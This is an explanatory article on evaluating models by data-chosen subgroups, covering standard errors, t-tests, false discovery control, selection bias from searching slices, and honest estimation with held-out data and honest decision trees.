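# Honest estimation and t-tests for evaluation subgroups chosen from the data

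## Slices, performance gaps and the t-test

Honest estimation measures how badly a model does on a subgroup of test cases that the evaluator found by searching the test results. The evaluator looks for weak subgroups in one part of the data and measures them in another. Evaluators compare results by topic, by language, or by the kind of person a record describes, because a single average can conceal a group of cases on which the model does much worse. Some groups will look weak by chance alone. Evaluators ordinarily use a t-test and its confidence interval to distinguish a real weakness from an accident of sampling, but both are reliable only if the subgroup was chosen without looking at the results used to test it.

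### How an average hides a weak slice

In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) describe a classifier that uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They measure its errors by log loss, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as the classifier assigns a lower probability to the right answer. A classifier that always assigned a probability of 50% to each answer would have a log loss of 0.693.

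| Group | People | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 |
| Women | 10,000 | 0.22 |
| Professional specialty (occupation) | 4,000 | 0.45 |
| High-school graduates | 9,800 | 0.33 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 |

The overall loss of 0.35 looks acceptable, but the loss for people with doctorates is 0.56, more than halfway from 0.35 to the loss from blind guessing. This group barely affects the average because it makes up only 1.3% of the records. Without it, the average loss would be about 0.347.

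An overall score can hide a large slice too, though. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) gave a language model 160 questions that each required finding a project's code in a set of linked tables. The model answered 102 correctly, or 64%. Half of the questions needed three table lookups and the other half needed one. The model got 35% of the three-lookup questions right and 92.5% of the one-lookup questions, so the overall figure describes neither half. The researchers built in this difficulty deliberately, so their audit illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't show how often such splits occur in ordinary test sets.

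### Items, scores, slices and gaps

An item is one test case, such as a question or a census record. Its score is a number that grades the model's output on that item, either 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a loss. A slice is a subgroup of items defined by their features, such as all questions on one topic or all records with "country = Germany" and "age 20 to 40". A gap is the difference between a slice's mean score and a stated reference.

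The choice of reference matters. Suppose an evaluator has 4,000 test questions, 100 in each of 40 topics, and a language model answers 3,200 of them (80%) correctly. Before running the model, the evaluator singled out one topic, contract law, because a law firm is thinking of buying the system. The model answers 70 of the 100 contract law questions correctly.

The most common comparison is between the slice and all other items. The model got 3,130 of the remaining 3,900 questions right, which is 80.3%, so the gap is −10.3 percentage points. Subtracting the overall 80% instead would give −10, because the overall figure includes the slice's own answers. The difference is small for a slice with a fortieth of the questions, but for a slice with half of them, using the overall figure would halve the gap.

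The evaluator can also compare the slice with a fixed target. If the law firm requires 75%, the gap is −5 points, regardless of how the model does on chemistry.

Finally, the evaluator may want to know whether model B is better than model A on the same slice. The gap is then the mean of the question-by-question differences. If B gets 12 contract-law questions right that A missed, and misses 6 that A got right, B is 6 points ahead. Chung and colleagues handle this case like the others by treating the two models as a single model whose loss on each item is the second model's loss minus the first's.

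### The standard error

A score of 70 out of 100 is a fact about those 100 questions. It is uncertain only as an estimate of accuracy on a larger population of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls accuracy on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across the larger population "generalized accuracy". The usual formula for the standard error suits generalized accuracy and overstates the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy. A law firm will ask its own questions rather than the evaluator's 100, so it needs to know the generalized accuracy.

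The standard error is the typical distance between a measured mean and the true one. For right-or-wrong scores it takes a few lines to derive. Suppose that the model's true accuracy on a topic is 80%. Each score is then 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, and its mean is 0.8. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is

0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16.

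In general this works out as p(1 − p), where p is the true accuracy. The variances of independent scores add up, so the total of 100 scores has a variance of 16. Dividing the total by 100 to get the mean divides the variance by 100², which leaves 0.0016. The standard error is the square root:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points.

If the model's true accuracy on a topic is 80%, its measured accuracy will fall between 72% and 88% in a little more than 19 samples out of 20. A measured 75% on one topic is therefore within the range expected from chance. The same formula gives a standard error of 0.6 points for the full set of 4,000 questions, so an evaluation can be precise overall but imprecise on every topic. Halving the standard error for a topic takes four times as many questions.

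The derivation assumes that scores are independent. A model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. The 100 questions per topic here are unrelated to each other.

### Testing a topic named in advance

A test begins with a null hypothesis, the claim that the evaluator tries to reject. For contract law, the null hypothesis is that the model is at least as accurate on this topic as on the others. Chung and colleagues' version, which uses losses, is that the loss in the slice is no higher than in the rest of the data. Both hypotheses are one-sided because the evaluator is looking only for weakness. The dividing line doesn't have to be zero. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a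 test hypothesis can name an effect of any size.

The t-statistic is the gap divided by the standard error of the gap. The evaluator does not know the true accuracies and puts the measured ones into the formula. At 70% the standard error of the topic is 4.6 points, and for the other 3,900 questions it is 0.6. For a difference between independent means the squares of the standard errors add, and the result is still 4.6 points after rounding, since nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small slice. So

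t = −10.3 / 4.6 ≈ −2.2.

The measured gap is a little over two standard errors below zero. (This form is Welch's t-test, one of several.)

The p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis and all the calculation's other assumptions are true. Here it is about 0.015. If the model were exactly as good at contract law as at everything else, about 15 in every 1,000 samples of questions would produce a shortfall at least this large relative to its standard error. A two-sided test, which counts large gaps in either direction, would give about 0.03.

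This p-value is calculated by assuming that the model is as good at contract law as elsewhere, so it is not the probability that the assumption is true, though people often read it that way. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 surveys with more than 15,000 participants and found such errors in every group, including people who teach statistics.

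The evaluator chooses a significance level in advance, conventionally 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. The contract law result meets this threshold. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is called a type I error, or a false discovery. The significance level limits how often this error happens over many uses of the test, but it does not make the contract law finding 95% certain.

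A confidence interval gives more information than the test's verdict. The 95% interval for the gap is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from about −19 points to −1. Intervals built this way contain the true gap in 95% of repeated samples, provided the assumptions hold. The interval also gives the test result, because a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects a gap of zero exactly when the 95% interval excludes zero, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Position*. Unlike the word "significant", the interval shows the evaluator that the data fit a minor gap of 1 point about as well as a serious gap of 19.

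At 100 questions the standard 95% intervals are slightly too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues simulated test sets in which the true accuracy could lie anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the standard interval contained it in only 92.5% of cases. They recommend the Wilson interval, an alternative for proportions, or a simple Bayesian one. For 70 right answers out of 100, the standard interval for accuracy runs from 61.0% to 79.0% and the Wilson interval from 60.4% to 78.1%. The choice between them doesn't change the conclusions in the example, since both include the law firm's 75% target. With a t of only −1.1 against that target, the evidence that the model falls short of it is much weaker than the evidence that the model does worse on contract law than on the other topics.

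A test can miss a real weakness as well as produce a false discovery. Power is the probability that a test detects a real gap, and it depends on the size of the gap. If the model's true accuracy were 70% on contract law and 80% elsewhere, a one-sided test at the 5% level on 100 questions would detect the difference about 70% of the time. If its true accuracy on contract law were 75%, the test would detect the difference only about 30% of the time. An evaluator who tests such a topic and finds nothing significant has learned little, and Greenland and colleagues warn against reading a large p-value as proof that no difference exists. Detecting small gaps takes many questions. In a worked example comparing two models, Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points with 80% power takes 969 questions.

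### Error rates for many tests

An evaluator who tests all 40 topics has 40 chances to make a false discovery. The 5% level limits the risk in each test separately, so the overall risk grows with the number of tests. Chung and colleagues calculate that eight tests at this level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false discovery when there are no real differences to find. It therefore makes sense to set an error rate for the whole family of tests, meaning all the tests the evaluator wants the guarantee to cover.

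The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false discovery in the family. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, considered this standard too strict for many purposes and proposed the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false discoveries among all reported discoveries, counted as zero when the evaluator reports none. Suppose an evaluator lists ten topics as weak and nine of them really are. Under the family-wise standard, this list counts as a failure, just as a list of ten false alarms would. Its share of false discoveries is only 10%, and the false discovery rate is the average of that share over repeated evaluations. When no topic is truly weak, the two rates are equal, because any list the evaluator reports is then 100% false.

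The choice between controlling the false discovery rate and the family-wise error rate depends on how much harm a false positive does. One of the cases Benjamini and Hochberg had in mind was screening for promising leads, where a few false ones do little harm as long as they don't overwhelm the follow-up work. The false discovery rate therefore suits a list of topics for engineers to look into. The family-wise rate is the better choice for a public statement that a model fails on contract law, where a mistake does more harm.

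### The slice came first

Every calculation above assumes that the evaluator chose contract law before seeing any scores. Benjamini and Hochberg make this assumption in passing when they treat the hypotheses in the family as known in advance. Greenland and colleagues include among the conditions for a valid p-value that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) attributes the problem to a mismatch between theory, which assumes that analysts choose hypotheses before anyone gathers data, and practice, where they get many of their hypotheses from looking at the data.

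One way to keep to the theory is to choose the subgroups before looking at the data. Evaluators have traditionally examined a limited set of predefined subgroups, according to Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025) in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), on language models that stand in for survey respondents, recommends this practice, with subgroups derived from the decision at stake and not from the data. The evaluator whose customer was a law firm did this. A good reason to search the data is that somebody otherwise has to think of the right subgroups, and Chung and colleagues doubt that practitioners can, even after working with their data for a long time.

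Suppose there was no law firm, and the evaluator instead ran the model, sorted the 40 topics by score, and found that contract law had the lowest score, 70 out of 100. The gap, standard error, t-statistic and computed p-value would all be the same as before, but the 5% limit on false discoveries would no longer hold.

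## Why a slice chosen after seeing the results looks worse than it is

The 5% limit fails because an evaluator who sorts topics by score is partly sorting them by luck. A topic's measured score is its true accuracy plus a sampling error, and the topic with the lowest score probably had a large negative error. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) describes the general case, in which the largest few of many estimates are likely to overstate their true values substantially. Statisticians call the average exaggeration selection bias, or the winner's curse. In this case, the "winner" is the topic with the lowest score.

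### The worst of 40 equal topics

Suppose the model's true accuracy is 80% on all 40 topics, so no topic is weaker than the others. Each measured score is then roughly a draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 80% and a standard error of 4 points. The expected score of the lowest-scoring topic depends on how far below 80% the lowest of 40 such draws falls on average.

For K independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the expected maximum is

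E(K) = K ∫ x Φ(x)^(K−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ(x) is the density at x and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The integral weights each value x by the chance that one draw lands there and the other K − 1 fall below it. The factor K appears because any of the draws could be the highest. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a general version of this formula that covers every rank. For 40 draws the result is 2.16. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the lowest of 40 topics will score on average

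80 − 2.16 × 4 = 71.4%.

The other 39 topics will average 80.2%, so the measured gap is almost −9 points when the true gap is zero. (Counting in whole right answers instead of using the normal curve gives 71.0%.)

| Slices searched | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Average score of the worst slice (100 questions each) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.8% |
| 40 | 2.16 | 71.4% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 70.0% |
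| 1,000 | 3.24 | 67.0% |

*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected maximum without integration as (0.2069 ln(ln K) + 0.942)⁴, which agrees with the table to within 0.01. Its formula for the standard deviation of the maximum gives 0.48 standard errors for 40 draws, or 1.9 points. The worst of 40 equal topics will therefore typically score between about 69% and 73%.

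Searching 1,000 slices instead of 10 only about doubles the exaggeration. Slice size matters more, because the exaggeration is a multiple of the standard error. If the evaluator cut the same 4,000 questions into 160 subtopics of 25, the standard error would double to 8 points and the worst subtopic would on average score below 60%. These figures assume the slices don't overlap. Overlapping slices share questions, so their scores tend to rise and fall together and the worst one is less extreme.

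The table also shows that some gaps are too large to be explained by a search through slices. In the test by Repantis and colleagues, the one-lookup and three-lookup questions differed by 57 points, more than nine standard errors, and searching any plausible number of slices would not produce such a gap by chance.

P-values suffer from the search too. If each of 40 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false discovery, the chance of at least one is

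1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%,

and the average number is two. In this example the true risk is a little lower, because scores come in whole questions. A topic has to score 72 or less to reach the 5% level, which happens 3.4% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the 40 does so is about 75%.

### When the topics really differ

Some of the variation between topics is usually real. Suppose the true accuracies are normally distributed around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the sampling error is still 4 points. The variances add, 9 + 16 = 25, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest of 40 will now score about 80 − 2.16 × 5 = 69.2%.

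Real differences account for only 9/25 of the variance in the measured scores. It follows that on average 9/25, or 36%, of a topic's measured deviation from 80% is real. Walters (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, sets out the formula for problems such as comparing the effectiveness of many schools:

expected true value = [σ² / (σ² + s²)] × measured value + [s² / (σ² + s²)] × overall mean,

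where σ is the standard deviation of the true values and s is the standard error of the measurement. For the worst topic this gives 0.36 × 69.2 + 0.64 × 80 = 76.1%. Its measured shortfall is 11 points and its expected true shortfall is 4. The adjustment is called shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the mean, and it moves the worst topic the most because that topic has the furthest to go.

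The true accuracy of this topic is still uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, and the topic may not be the weakest of the 40. The lowest true accuracy among the 40 will average 80 − 2.16 × 3 = 73.5%, below the 76.1% expected for the topic with the lowest score.

An evaluator has to estimate the true standard deviation of 3 points from the data. Walters estimates the true variance by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured scores, which here gives 25 − 16 = 9. With only 40 topics this estimate is rough: Walters's formula gives it a standard error of 5.6, so the data are also consistent with no real variation or with a true standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The share of a measured deviation that is real could be anything from zero to a little over half.

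Evidence from actual language-model benchmarks suggests that raw topic scores are too spread out. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) drew small samples from question sets, estimated each model's accuracy by topic, and compared the estimates with the scores on the full sets. They repeated this 1,000 times. On multiple-choice questions, shrunken estimates had a mean squared error about 30% lower than plain topic averages. These estimates were shrunk towards a prediction based on features of the model and topic, not towards the overall mean. But on text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, the plain averages were slightly more accurate.

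Shrinkage is right on average over topics, but it can be badly wrong about an unusual one. If the model's true accuracy on one topic were 68%, its shrunken score would average 75.7%, which would hide most of a serious weakness. Walters accepts that an analyst who cares about one particular unit and worries about the worst case might reasonably prefer the unshrunken estimate. The 76% figure is therefore a good guess when the evaluator knows only the topic's score, but the model could still be weak on that topic.

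### Splits kept because they look large

Selection bias can arise even with only two groups. *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) gives an example with groups L and R. An algorithm computes the average outcome in each group. It reports the groups separately if the average for L exceeds the average for R by more than a threshold c, and otherwise pools them. Over all possible samples, the measured difference between L and R is an unbiased estimate of the true difference. But in the samples where the algorithm splits the groups, the measured difference is always above c, and its average is larger than the true difference.

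If each group has 100 questions and the true accuracies are near 80%, the standard error of the difference is √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 points. A threshold of 5 points then gives these results:

| True difference | Samples in which the algorithm splits | Average measured difference in those samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 19% | 8.1 points |
| 5 points | 50% | 9.5 points |
| 10 points | 81% | 11.9 points |
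| 20 points | over 99% | 20.1 points |

A true difference of 20 points passes the threshold with or without luck, so almost no bias remains. If the true difference is only 5 points, it passes only when chance inflates the estimate, and the algorithm then reports nearly double the true value. The same bias occurs in searches for genetic variants linked to a disease. According to *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis*, the estimated effect of a variant that passed a significance test on the same data tends to be too large unless the test had 100% power.

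A decision tree repeats this kind of choice many times. The standard algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), starts with all the items, tries every available way to split them in two, and keeps the split that best separates high scores from low ones. It then splits each part the same way. The final groups are called leaves. Athey and Imbens point out that the algorithm tends to put items with extreme scores in the same leaf even when those scores are flukes, so the leaf averages are more extreme than they would be in an independent sample.

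The exaggeration grows with each split. Suppose the true accuracy is 80% throughout the 4,000 questions, and the algorithm can choose among ten unrelated ways of halving a group at each step. After the first split, the lower half will score about 78.8% on average. If the evaluator follows the lower half each time, the average falls over the next four splits to 77.1%, 74.8%, 71.4% and about 67%, in a leaf of 125 questions. For 125 questions named in advance, the standard error would be only 3.6 points. CART users normally prune the tree afterwards to remove splits that don't help on other data. Pruning limits the number of splits, but the averages in the remaining leaves still come from the same data used to choose the splits.

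León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, measured this exaggeration in simulated clinical trials. The treatment did nothing for a subgroup of about one patient in eight and helped the rest. León and Anderson used three methods to search for patients whom the treatment harmed. The true hazard ratio in the subgroup, which is the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it, was 1. When the methods reported a harmed subgroup, the uncorrected hazard ratio was on average 57% to 63% too high. In another design, the treatment cut the rate in the subgroup by a quarter, a hazard ratio of 0.75, but one method reported an average of 1.59 in trials with 500 patients, which made a helpful treatment look harmful.

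### The estimate and the p-value

Selection causes an error in the estimate and another in the p-value, and correcting one does not correct the other. In the contract law example, the score of 70% is probably below the true accuracy. The p-value of 0.015 is also too small, because the evaluator picked the lowest of 40 topics instead of naming one in advance. Suppose the true accuracy is 80% on every topic. A topic named in advance would then score 70% or below in 1.1% of evaluations (the t-test's 1.5% approximates this figure), but at least one of the 40 topics would score that low in about 36% of evaluations.

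A stricter test produces fewer false discoveries but makes the estimates that pass it more exaggerated. In the two-group example, raising the threshold from 5 to 10 points cuts the chance of splitting two equal groups from 19% to 4%. But when the true difference is 5 points, the average reported difference rises from 9.5 to 13.1 points.

Shrinking the estimate doesn't correct the p-value either. With the variances assumed above, contract law's 70% becomes 76.4%, which is a better guess at the true accuracy but doesn't measure how often such a search would turn up a false weakness. An ordinary confidence interval has both problems, since its center is off and its width isn't adjusted for the choice of slice. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) notes that such intervals don't contain the true value at their stated rate. Formal corrections exist, including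 one in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) that adjusts less when one candidate is far ahead of the rest.

### Searching without running tests

These calculations depend on how many slices the evaluator could have ended up reporting, not on how many tests they ran. If someone looks at a bar chart of 40 topics and tests only the topic with the shortest bar, the selection bias is the same as if they had tested all 40.

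Numerical features make the search larger than it seems. Suppose an evaluator plots a model's errors against people's ages and draws a band around the worst stretch. If the band can start and end at any multiple of five years from 20 to 70, there are 55 possible bands. Combining features adds many more. León and Anderson count up to 136 candidate subgroups from two measurements with four possible cut points each: 16 one-sided conditions, such as "age above 40", and 120 pairs of those conditions. Many of the candidates overlap, so the bias is smaller than it would be for 136 separate slices, but an analyst who tried a few cut points by eye might remember only the last one.

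Leaving data out can have the same effect. Suppose the contract law questions carry four tags with 25 questions each, and the evaluator drops the tag with the highest score because its questions look unrepresentative. The highest of four draws is on average 1.03 standard errors above the mean, according to a table of expected values from the University of Washington. Each tag's score has a standard error of 8 points, so dropping the highest lowers the average score by about 2.7 points, even if the model is equally good at all four.

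*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that evaluators in practice tend to exclude very small subgroups or merge them into a category such as "other". This doesn't select for bad luck if the rule depends only on the number of items and is fixed before anyone looks at the scores, but merging groups after seeing which ones scored badly does. People rarely record every chart they looked at, so the evaluator often can't work out afterwards how many slices were considered.

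### Birth signs and aspirin

The best-known demonstration comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in more than 17,000 people with a suspected heart attack. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, reports that 804 of the 8,587 patients who received aspirin died within a month, against 1,016 of the 8,600 who received a placebo, a proportional reduction of 23% (p < 0.000001). To show how unreliable subgroup results can be, the researchers divided the patients by astrological birth sign and pooled the signs in which aspirin seemed to do least.

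| Birth sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin appeared useless for people born under Libra or Gemini. At the other extreme, it appeared to halve the death rate among Capricorns.

This is close to what the expected-maximum calculation predicts if aspirin works equally well for everyone. Researchers usually analyze such effects using the logarithm of the odds ratio, where zero means no effect. The overall result was −0.26. Each sign had about 150 deaths, which gives a standard error of about 0.17. The highest and lowest of 12 draws each lie 1.63 standard errors from the mean on average, or 0.28. The worst sign should therefore be near +0.02, which is no benefit, and the best near −0.54, a 42% reduction in the odds of death.

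According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the editors of *The Lancet* wanted to publish a table of subgroup results, and the researchers agreed on condition that its first line compared birth signs. Peto advises relying on the overall result in such a table and giving the individual subgroups little weight, which amounts to shrinkage that assumes the true differences between subgroups are close to zero.

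A chosen subgroup can also look better than it is, as in ISIS-1, an earlier trial of atenolol, a drug that slows the heart. A table from CTSU, the Oxford unit where Peto worked, reports a 30% reduction in deaths over the first two days for all patients and a 71% reduction for those born under Leo. None of the other 11 signs had a significant reduction on its own. When the researchers counted deaths over the first eight days instead, only Scorpio had a significant benefit.

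Doctors and regulators do act on subgroup results that sound plausible. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a trial, reported in 1978, in which aspirin did not seem to prevent strokes in women who had recently had a transient ischemic attack, a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain. The US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin for this use in men only, and did not include women until 1998. Low power may explain the trial's result as well as selection does, since only 179 of the 585 patients were women.

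## Searching on one half and measuring on the other

Bad luck on one set of questions doesn't carry over to another. An evaluator can therefore avoid selection bias by using some of the questions to choose slices and the rest to measure them. Athey and Imbens call a method honest if it doesn't use the same information to choose the groups and to estimate their averages, and adaptive if it does. Honest estimation needs no formula for the size of the bias, and it works with any kind of search. But it leaves less data for each step.

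### The procedure

The order of the steps matters:

1. Divide the items at random into a discovery half and a held-out half.
2. Search the discovery half for weak slices, by any method.
3. Write down the chosen slices, the reference for each gap, the tests and the significance level.
4. Score the held-out half, measure the chosen slices there and run the tests, once.

With 4,000 questions in 40 topics, the evaluator can split each topic separately, so that both halves have 50 questions on every topic. The halves don't have to be equal, and the best proportions depend on the purpose. Related questions should stay together. If ten questions concern the same contract and the model misreads that contract, putting five of them in each half lets the same chance error affect both. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a text dataset with a flaw of this kind. All 114,321 evaluation rows used phrases that also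 occurred in the training data, and the phrase determined the label. This happened even though the builders had kept whole families of rows out of training and no evaluation row repeated a training row word for word. Their records included the count of overlapping rows from the start, but nobody read it.

The evaluator can search in any way, including drawing charts, moving cut points, growing decision trees, reading the wrong answers and following hunches. They don't need to count the slices they consider, which people can rarely do.

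A program has to be able to apply the written description of a slice to unseen questions. "Questions on contract law" meets this requirement, but "hard questions on contract law" does so only if the evaluator also says how to recognize a hard question without looking at the model's answers.

The held-out half can be used only once. If contract law turns out to be unremarkable there, and the evaluator goes back, picks another topic and tests that too, the held-out half has become part of the search. Drawing a new random split after a disappointing result has the same effect, so it makes sense to record the random seed beforehand. It is safer still not to run the model on the held-out questions until the list of slices is final.

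*EvalTree* (2025) introduces a method for finding the weaknesses of language models and evaluates it this way. It randomly splits each of MATH (mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and DS-1000 (data-science coding tasks) into a profiling set and a test set. It identifies weaknesses on the profiling set and measures accuracy on the matching items in the test set. It also profiles models on MATH and tests them on a separate benchmark, CollegeMath. This is a more demanding check because a weakness that is real on MATH-style problems may not extend to other mathematics.

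Suppose that in the discovery half of the 4,000 questions, contract law has the lowest score, 33 out of 50 (66%). The evaluator writes down that topic and then opens the held-out half, where the model answers 37 of the 50 contract law questions correctly (74%) and 80.3% of the others. The gap is −6.3 points with a standard error of 6.3, so t is −1.0 and the 95% interval runs from about −19 to +6. The model may well be weaker on contract law, but there is too little data to tell. Combining the two halves would use all the questions and give a score of 70 out of 100, but it would bring back the bias, because half of those questions were used to choose the topic.

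### Why it works

Let D stand for the discovery half, including the model's scores on it, and S for the slice that the evaluator chose from it. Let μ(S) be the model's true mean score on that slice and m its measured mean on the held-out items that belong to the slice. The claim is that

E[m | D] = μ(S),

which means that for any given discovery half, the held-out mean is correct on average.

Once D is given, S is a fixed slice, as if someone had named it before the evaluation. The held-out scores are independent of D, so choosing S from D doesn't favor held-out items that happened to score high or low. The held-out items in S are therefore an ordinary random sample from the slice, and their mean score is an unbiased estimate of the slice's true mean. This holds for every possible D, so it also holds on average over all of them, however the search used D to choose S.

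The same argument applies to the test. Given D, the held-out gap is an ordinary difference between means for a fixed slice, so the usual standard error applies and a 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues state the result for a model's squared error, where the held-out estimate is approximately normal around the true value given the discovery data. Athey and Imbens point out that this requires no assumption about how complicated the search was.

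The argument fails in the discovery half because S depends on the scores being averaged. If 40 topics all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each half has 50 questions per topic, the topic that scores lowest in the discovery half will average 67.8% there and 80% in the held-out half. If the true accuracies instead vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, that topic will average 66.2% in the discovery half and 77.0% in the held-out half. The shrinkage formula would also predict 77.0%, but it needs an estimate of how much the true accuracies vary, which isn't needed to compute the held-out score.

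The proof treats the questions as draws from a larger population, so it applies to generalized accuracy. It would fail for accuracy on these particular 100 contract law questions, because the two halves would no longer be independent. If the discovery half contained more than its share of the wrong answers, the held-out half would have to contain fewer.

### How an honest tree chooses its splits

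An evaluator can get honest estimates by growing an ordinary decision tree on the discovery half, sorting the held-out items into its leaves and averaging their scores in each leaf. Athey and Imbens also changed the rule for growing the tree, because a tree whose leaf averages will be re-estimated on new data should be grown with a slightly different objective.

CART, the standard algorithm, chooses the split that minimizes the squared distances between the scores and their leaf means. For any tree,

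sum of (score − leaf mean)² = sum of (score)² − sum of (leaf mean)²,

where all three sums run over items. The scores are the same whichever split the algorithm picks, so minimizing the left side amounts to maximizing the average squared leaf mean. Suppose a leaf with 75% accuracy splits into two equal parts with 70% and 80%. The average squared mean rises from 0.5625 to (0.49 + 0.64)/2 = 0.565. Any split whose two sides differ raises it at least a little, even if the difference is pure chance, so this rule never signals when to stop. CART deals with that afterwards by pruning, with a penalty per leaf that it picks by cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on part of the data and checking on the rest).

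The honest criterion, which the algorithm also maximizes, is

average of (leaf mean)² − (1/N_d + 1/N_h) × sum over leaves of S²,

where N_d and N_h are the numbers of items in the discovery and held-out halves and S² is the variance of the scores within a leaf. (Athey and Imbens label this an estimate of the expected squared error, but it estimates the negative of that error, up to a constant, so larger is better.)

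The average squared leaf mean rewards separating strong items from weak ones. The 1/N_d part corrects an upward bias in that reward. Each measured mean contains sampling error, so its square is too large on average by the variance of the mean, which is S² divided by the number of items in the leaf. The 1/N_h part penalizes the error that the held-out half will make in measuring each leaf, which is larger in small leaves. Both variances are weighted by the leaf's share of the items. A leaf with a tenth as many items as another has ten times the variance and a tenth of the weight, so every leaf adds about the same penalty, whatever its size.

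For right-or-wrong scores at 80% accuracy, S² is 0.16. With 2,000 items in each half, the penalty for an extra leaf is 2 × 0.16/2,000 = 0.00016. The gain from a split that puts a share q of the items on one side is q(1 − q) × (difference)². If the split divides the items equally, the gain offsets the penalty once the two sides differ by 2.5 points. A smaller leaf needs a larger difference. If the split separates a single topic from the other 39, the difference has to exceed 8 points.

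Both thresholds equal about 1.4 standard errors of the measured difference, well short of conventional significance. In the discovery half, the lowest of 40 equally good topics will be about 12 points below the rest, so the honest criterion would usually split it off. The criterion makes trees more useful on average, but only the held-out half protects against mistaking a chance difference for a real one.

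The penalty matters little in this setting because, as Athey and Imbens note, it hardly changes how the algorithm ranks candidate splits for ordinary scores. They still cross-validate within the discovery half because their criterion becomes too optimistic as the tree grows. Early splits group items with similar extreme scores, which makes the variance within leaves look smaller than it would be in new data.

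They designed the method for treatment effects, where the penalty does more. The squared leaf mean becomes the squared difference between treated and untreated people in the leaf, and the variance term becomes

S²(treated)/p + S²(untreated)/(1 − p),

where p is the share of people treated. A feature such as age may predict the outcome without changing the effect of the treatment. Splitting on age then makes people within each leaf more alike, which reduces the variance of the estimated effects, so the honest criterion can favor the split even if both leaves have the same effect.

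### What honesty gains and costs

Athey and Imbens tested their method on simulated experiments in which they knew the true effects. Each simulated person had 2, 10 or 20 features. Some features changed the treatment's effect, some changed only the outcome and, in the designs with 10 or 20 features, some did nothing. Each half had 500 or 1,000 people. They compared four rules for growing trees, each in an adaptive and an honest version, and checked how often a 90% confidence interval contained the true effect.

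Across all four rules, the adaptive intervals contained the true effect 74% to 89% of the time, and the honest intervals 89% to 92%. The table gives the results for causal trees, the rule Athey and Imbens prefer. Its last column compares an adaptive tree that used all 1,000 people for both steps with an honest tree that used 500 for each.

| Design | Adaptive 90% intervals containing the truth | Honest 90% intervals containing the truth | Adaptive squared error ÷ honest squared error |
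|---|---|---|---|
| 2 features | 85% | 90% | 0.91 |
| 10 features | 81–83% | 89–90% | 0.93 |
| 20 features | 80–81% | 90% | 0.76 |

A ratio below 1 means that the adaptive tree was more accurate. The honest tree's squared error was 10%, 8% and 32% larger in the three designs. (The row label in the original table inverts this ratio.) None of the other three rules gave a ratio above 1 either. In the simulation, honest estimation worsened the fit but gave confidence intervals with their stated coverage, although the paper's introduction refers to improvements in fit.

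The loss has two sources. The leaf averages rest on fewer people, and the search is more likely to miss the real differences. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (Hou and Fernández-Loría, 2025) isolates the second source in a tree with a single split. In the example, people who have a certain feature gain θ from a treatment, people who lack it lose θ, and no other feature matters. If the tree splits on any other feature, both leaves have a true average effect of zero. An honest tree then correctly estimates zero for each leaf, but zero is wrong for everybody in it. An adaptive tree exaggerates the effect when it finds the right feature, but it finds that feature more often because it searches twice as much data. On balance, its estimate for an individual is less biased in this example.

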